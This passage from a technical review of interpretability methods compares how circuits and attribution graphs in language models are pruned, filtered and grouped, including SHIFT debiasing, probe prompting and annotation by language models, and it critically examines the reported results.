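The nodes were attention heads, MLPs and combinations of the two, not learned features. For every sample, Chen and colleagues made two altered texts. One kept the background but removed the target skill, and the other tested what the model predicts from the last token alone, as when "Francis" leads to "Bacon". They built circuits for all three texts and scored each path through the network:

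skill effect = share of samples whose original circuit contains the path while neither altered circuit does

A path that appears whether or not the text requires the skill gets a low score, even if it strongly influences the output. Scoring paths this way directly separates influence from relevance, but it requires a good altered text for every skill.

The filtered circuits matched the expected relations between skills much better. Induction should include the previous-token skill. With ACDC, a standard pruning method, only 19% of the edges in the induction circuit were also in the previous-token circuit, and filtering raised this to 74%. Comparing years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15") should involve the previous-token skill but not induction. Filtering raised its overlap with the previous-token skill from 11% to 68%, but its overlap with induction only from 5% to 13%. Results were similar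 with four other pruning methods.

Unrelated skills could have hidden these relations in the original circuits. But the filter also removes paths that got in by chance, because it requires a path to appear in a large share of samples. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from removing unrelated skills and how much from removing chance paths. An earlier version of the paper, *Skill Path* (2024), looked at the paths that appeared in more than half of the circuits for the altered texts. Only about 10% to 20% of them belonged to none of the skills studied, so most of what the filter treats as background may be closely related to those skills.

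The ablation results are good evidence that the paths matter, but not that they are specific to particular skills. Removing 500 random paths left the original output intact on 18% to 30% of samples, while removing the paths for any one skill left it intact on at most 8%. But removing a skill's paths had this effect on every kind of sample, including those that didn't need the skill. Removing the in-context learning paths, for instance, destroyed the output on samples that needed only the previous-token skill. Chen and colleagues would expect this if complex skills contain simpler ones, but it would also happen if every skill's set included paths that the model needs for any text.

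### Should generic features stay in the graph?

The main argument for leaving out generic features is that they clutter the graph. If features for "this is a math problem" appear in the graph for every sum, they don't help a reader see how the model got 95 rather than 42.

Without the off-task features, what remains no longer explains the output by itself, so Ameisen and colleagues don't score the simplified diagrams that omit them. Chen and colleagues also don't use the usual faithfulness tests, because their skill paths cannot reproduce the model's full output. In both cases, readers have no measure of how much of the behaviour the simplified explanation covers.

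Li and Subramani give another reason to keep generic components. Models may generalise well because they reuse the same operations in many contexts, which would make the shared part of a circuit worth studying in its own right. Li and Subramani also caution that a component may be shared because every task needs it, not because the tasks use the same algorithm.

Part of the disagreement disappears once researchers say what they hold constant. Like the "this is Python" features in Gemma 9B, the maths features can be left out of a circuit under mean ablation but not under zero ablation. Mean ablation therefore explains how the features in the circuit produce the answer, given that the model recognises a sum. Li and Subramani's results fit this distinction. Switching from zero to mean ablation raised the specificity gap for neuron circuits from 29.4 to 36.1 points with integrated gradients and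 from 26.8 to 30.7 with relevance patching. This would happen if zeroing generic neurons had caused some of the damage between tasks.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest simplifying a graph more systematically by comparing a family of related prompts and excluding the features present on all of them. For addition, this would remove the maths features and keep those for particular digits. But the result depends heavily on which prompts are in the family. Two of their acronym prompts are about the "National Digital Analytics Group" and the "International Advanced Security Group". If these two formed the family, the rule could remove the features for the word "Group", even though they supply the last letter of both acronyms.

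The rule could also remove the most useful feature in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues' twelve prompts that end in "during" had no active feature in common. But if a larger set of such prompts shared a general "say 'during'" feature, the rule would delete it because it appears on every prompt, and keep the narrower features that differ between prompts.

A feature can also be active on every prompt but at different strengths. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on singular subjects and 3 on plural ones, and the model uses the difference to choose the verb. The rule would exclude this feature, even though a comparison of paired inputs would give it a large effect. The rule would also keep the schools feature unless every prompt in the family activated it. A rule based on how much a feature's effect varies across the family would keep the subject-number feature, but it could also keep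 features whose effects vary for reasons unrelated to the task.

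## Studies in which people or models sort the surviving features

Separating relevant features from off-task ones requires judging each feature that survives pruning. Researchers first did this by hand and have since tried fixed rules and language models. The judgments are most informative when researchers then test them by changing the features in the running model.

### Removing features that people judge irrelevant

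The classifier of professors and nurses, whose circuit consisted mostly of features unrelated to profession, comes from a test of human judgement. Marks and colleagues wanted to remove the classifier's reliance on gender using only its original training data, in which no example shows that gender is the wrong signal. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

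1. Build a sparse feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the training data, using zero ablation.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero in the model.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

For the second step, they looked at the passages that activated each feature most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

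They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignores gender agrees with the gender label half the time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
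| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck is a competing method that gives the classifier only a text's similarity to each of a set of concepts. The two skylines use the balanced labels to find the 55 neurons, or the 55 features in the circuit, that contribute most to gender accuracy. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced labels.

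The improvement came from male nurses and female professors, for whom accuracy rose from 24.5% to 84.5% with SHIFT. Accuracy on the other two groups fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. These figures follow from the first two columns because the groups are equally large.

The relevance judgements evidently carried causal information, since removing 55 features made the classifier much better at the intended task. Matching the feature skyline is weaker evidence for the judgements, because any two sets of 55 features out of 67 share at least 43. The comparison also lacks a row for 55 randomly chosen features, which would have tested the human choices more directly. SHIFT's lead over the skyline in the last column is unreliable, because the skyline's three figures cannot all be right if the groups are equally large. Whichever group scored 62.9%, another would have to score above 100%.

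Marks and colleagues abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron skyline, which doesn't require interpretation, also did much worse than SHIFT. These neurons were coordinates of component outputs, and the hidden neurons inside the MLPs might have done better.

The irrelevant features made up 82% of this pruned circuit. That share is probably unusually high, because in the training data gender predicted the label just as well as profession did.

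### Was the task too easy?

Many of the gender features may just detect words such as "she". The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tests this by ablating the 55 features in two groups. Ten of them are from the SAE for the token embeddings, where the model has not yet combined information from different words.

| Features ablated | Profession accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
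|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 embedding features | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| 45 other features | 84 | 58.5 |
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |

The ten embedding features account for most of the improvement. An even simpler method, which needs no SAE, is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and train a new classifier on layer 1 of the same model. This classifier reached a profession accuracy of 93.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

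Word deletion did less well on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, reaching 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT without retraining. If the author chose layer 1 because it scored well on the balanced set, word deletion also benefited from information that SHIFT does not use. The 45 later features were useful on their own, so the judgements about them had some value, although many of these features may also respond to particular words.

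A commenter accepted the main criticism but pointed out that the experiment had ruled out one way SHIFT could fail. Retraining on the biased data could have let the classifier recover gender from whatever the ablation left behind, but gender accuracy fell further, to 52.0%. The commenter saw only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work where word deletion fails. Inspecting the features, as SHIFT does, can reveal an unwanted signal nobody had thought of, which is an advantage over word deletion because that method requires knowing the signal in advance.

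According to the post, follow-up studies by Karvonen and colleagues and by Casademunt and colleagues found promising results on more complex datasets, but still in fairly artificial settings. The commenter suggested an Amazon reviews task from the Karvonen study as a better place to compare SHIFT with word deletion. A harder test would use concepts that no list of words can separate. The post proposes improving a deception detector, or making a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) less favourable to flattery.

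### Grouping features by hand

Analysts of attribution graphs use relevance judgements to decide what to include in a diagram, not to change the model. Ameisen and colleagues combine features that play a similar role on the prompt into supernodes and omit many of the others.

Annotators label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. Features that respond to or promote particular words are the easiest to label, and those in the middle layers are harder. Annotators then group features that have similar contexts, similar effects on the output or similar edges. Ideally, the features in a group promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.

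Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features according to their output directions or their edges, but in 2025 they judged that no automated method could produce all the groupings they needed. One difficulty is that the right grouping depends on the question. A feature for "digital" belongs with other features for words that start with D when the question is about an acronym, but with features for technology when it is about computers, even though the feature's output directions are the same in both cases.

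Grouping features by hand is slow and covers only a small part of the graph. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate that an experienced analyst needs about two hours per prompt. They also examined a public annotation of Gemma-2-2B's graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The annotation sorts 21 features into five groups, while their own version of the graph had 1,182 features after pruning. The annotation has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through at least one error node or ungrouped feature.

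Features can also be grouped neatly and still be mislabeled. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they labeled a feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The two kinds of feature look alike in ordinary text, where a 5 often comes next. They could check what such features do by running the model on every two-digit sum, but in few other subjects can every input be listed.

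### Clustering by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping of MLP neurons in circuits from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they calculated how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely answers. These two lists include long-range effects, which an analyst can miss by looking only at nearby words. In a separate test on ordinary text, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

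To compare two neurons, Arora and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, b, and set negative values to zero. The combined similarity is the harmonic mean:

s = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so b is set to zero. Their combined similarity is 0, which helps keep them apart. An ordinary average would be 0.45.

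With 64 groups, k-means, a standard clustering method, produced groups of very uneven size, and 10.3% of the pairs within groups had opposite effects on every answer. Using the harmonic mean and a suitable normalisation made the groups much more even and left practically no opposed pairs. These results support the view that standard clustering is inadequate, but the better groups were not sharply separated either, with a silhouette score of only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Arora and colleagues also still had to choose the number of groups.

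They also compared labels written by people and by language models for eight groups in the Dallas circuit and related ones. A second model read each label and predicted how the group would respond to each token and affect each answer. For responses to tokens, the predictions had an average correlation of about 0.78 with the true values for both kinds of label. For effects on answers, the average was 0.65 for the human labels and 0.81 for the models' labels. The models probably had an advantage here because the method generates several candidate labels and keeps the highest-scoring one.

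### Probe prompting

A feature's activity on one prompt often fits several labels. In the Dallas graph, one feature is most active on "is", so it could detect that word or help prepare the answer. Birardi and Paulo have a language model write four or five similar prompts, called probes, and measure the feature's activity on each. The feature also responded to "as" and "the", most strongly to a "the" directly before "capital city", so they labelled it 'say "capital"'.

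Fixed rules then assign each feature to one of four roles:

- **Dictionary.** The feature peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes.
- **Concept.** It peaks on several related content words.
- **Relationship.** It is active across much of the prompt without a clear peak.
- **Say X.** It peaks on function words near a particular content word, in layer 7 or later.

The method groups features that have the same role and name, and leaves out features that behave inconsistently. For the Dallas prompt, it put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups. Completeness was 0.83 and the replacement score was 0.53. Both were better than for the human annotation, but the method used about 22 times as many features.

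Birardi and Paulo test the groups by using them to change the model's answer. For example, they suppress the features grouped under one state and its capital, amplify those grouped under another, and check whether the model names the second capital. They compare the grouped features with random features from outside the groups, matched for number and layer, and with the most influential features, matched for total influence.

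| Task | Pairs | Grouped features (% successful) | Random features (% successful) | Most influential features (% successful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The 0.7% figure for random features on state capitals is probably too low. It is meant to be the best of three draws, which can't be worse than the average draw, but Birardi and Paulo report 4.6% for single random draws elsewhere in the paper. The gap is large with either figure, which suggests that influence poorly predicts which features carry a particular answer, even though pruning rules rank features by it.

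The success rates for grouped features are the best of several attempts. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups and, where necessary, different strengths. With all three kinds of group at a fixed strength, the success rates were 31.4%, 6.7%, 23.5% and 4.4%, in the order of the table. They used the most influential features as a single set, so there were no combinations to choose from.

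A smaller experiment suggests that the extra attempts are not the whole explanation. With Dallas as the target and 49 other states as sources, the automated groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38. When Birardi and Paulo kept the human-chosen features but shuffled their labels, the swaps never succeeded, although they again tried all seven combinations. The human annotation was also far more economical, with an average of four amplified features per swap compared with about 97 for the automated groups. (In both cases, the suppressed features came from the automated groups, so the comparison tests only the amplified ones.)

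Removing the old answer was much easier. Single draws of random features removed it in 74% to 88% of cases, more often than the grouped features did on three of the four tasks. An intervention that only removes the old answer is therefore weak evidence for a label, and one that produces a specific new answer is much stronger evidence.

The interventions also showed that some features were mislabeled. In one swap from Windows to Oculus, amplifying the "company" features made the model likely to name the product, the Rift, instead of the company's founder. Those features seem to represent the product more than the company.

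### Features shared between prompts

Birardi and Paulo also measured how many features the graphs for different entities share. The overlap in the table is the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one, averaged over pairs of entities.

| Task | Early layers (%) | Late layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 54.3 | 29.3 |
| Authors of books | 34.7 | 18.4 |
| Founders of companies | 49.6 | 16.4 |
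| First names of painters | 30.2 | 21.2 |

Prompts share 1.4 to 3 times as much in early layers as in late ones, as one would expect if early features represent the words and structure of the question and late features represent the particular answer. The original evidence showed a larger difference, with overlaps of 80% to 92% in the first two layers and 0% to 50% in the last ones, but it came from a single pair of prompts, about Dallas and Oakland, and used a different measure. Birardi and Paulo later found that this pair overlaps more than about 93% of the pairs of states do.

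Features that appear in both graphs with the same label carry 53% of the total influence for state capitals, but only 25% for book authors. Excluding features common to a family of prompts to remove generic ones could therefore remove half of the influence or more.

The labels are also less stable for books. Of the features shared between two graphs, 39.7% ended up in groups with unrelated meanings, compared with 7.3% for state capitals. Birardi and Paulo suspect that their rules handle literary names badly.

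### Annotation by language models

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have GPT-5 mini, a language model, group the features. The model first describes each feature using the tokens it promotes or suppresses and five texts that activate it. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and merges, renames or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with 585.

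Patel and colleagues instructed the model to leave a feature ungrouped if it had no meaningful connection to the prompt or the answer. On 100 prompts about capitals, with about 45 features left per prompt after pruning, the model left 40% of the features ungrouped. When they used MLP neurons instead, it left 78% ungrouped. These percentages are rough estimates of how many influential nodes look off-task, based only on the nodes' descriptions.

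Discarding features that look irrelevant can defeat the purpose of the graph. For example, a model told to do this might leave the gender features out of a diagram of the profession classifier.

Grammar poses a similar risk because the model is instructed to leave most grammatical features ungrouped, with "say a relative clause" as an example of an invalid group. Yet the verb agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues rely on features for the boundaries of relative clauses. The instructions include an exception for prompts about grammar, so the result may depend on whether the model classifies "The girls that the teacher sees" as one.

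On another prompt, the pipeline kept features that a reader might have discarded. Gemma-2-2B completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the annotated graph contained groups of features related to rivers. The prompt doesn't mention water, but the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues found this case by annotating 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and having another language model select ten for people to review, two of which were interesting.

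They also compared the groups with human annotations of 15 graphs by giving a language model a description of each group and testing whether it could recognise the group's members. In the first test, it had to find the one member among ten features. In the second, it had to find the five texts out of ten that activated members. They did not measure how often people and the model that sorted the features put the same feature in the same group.

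| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Correct feature (%) | Correct texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 26.9 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random | – | 22.1 | 54.7 |

GPT-5 mini's groups did better than the person's on the first test and about equally well on the second. The first test favours the model's groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of feature descriptions that the test uses. The wrong options also came from ungrouped features, so they are harder to rule out when a person groups only 34 features and leaves many relevant ones ungrouped. They are easier to spot if the model has already grouped every feature that looks relevant. Two other judge models gave similar results, so the choice of judge is unlikely to explain the difference.

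On the prompts about capitals, the model should represent the state or country as a step between the city and the capital, so the pipeline's output could be checked against a known answer. The pipeline found a group for this step on 97 of 100 prompts. On two others it missed features that were present, and on one the pruned graph contained no such features. Setting the group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling them raised it. Because changing random features can also lower the probability of an answer, the increase is better evidence that the labels are right.

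The grouping clearly failed to explain arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two routes, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition prompts, but only 12 of the 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. These groups still scored 87% and 70% on the two recognition tests, well above chance. The tests measure whether the members of a group belong together, so a group called "digits" can score well without explaining anything about addition.

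### Which judgements the studies test

| Method | Basis for sorting | Test in the running model | Error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT (Marks and colleagues) | People inspect each feature | Ablates the features judged irrelevant | Stay in the classifier |
| Manual groups (Ameisen and colleagues) | People inspect features and edges | Suppresses groups and checks the direction of the effect | Stay in the graph without a label |
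| ADAG (Arora and colleagues) | Clustering by causes and effects | Steers selected groups | None, because the nodes are neurons |
| Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | Rules applied to extra prompts | Swaps answers, with matched controls | Excluded |
| Annotation (Patel and colleagues) | A language model reads descriptions | Changes the intermediate step on prompts about capitals | Excluded |

Only SHIFT directly tests whether features judged irrelevant are irrelevant, by removing them and checking performance on the intended task. The other methods mostly test the groups they keep. The annotation study relies mainly on another language model's judgement of whether the groups make sense, and its interventions cover only one kind of prompt. The controls in probe prompting, which involve ungrouped features, rarely produced a chosen answer but often removed the existing one. Some of these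 features may therefore be necessary, although amplifying random features could also disrupt the model generally.

None of these methods can judge an error node by its meaning, because it has no typical texts to inspect. Birardi and Paulo suspect that this contributed to their poor results on the painters task. Errors made up 17% of the nodes there, the highest share of the four tasks. The scores for grouped graphs don't separate errors from ungrouped features either.

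Researchers can measure an error node's effect even without a label for it. The feature skyline ranked features by how much they contributed to gender accuracy, and with balanced data, researchers could rank error nodes the same way. Removing the highest-ranked error nodes would be riskier than removing features, because one error vector can contain information about both gender and profession.
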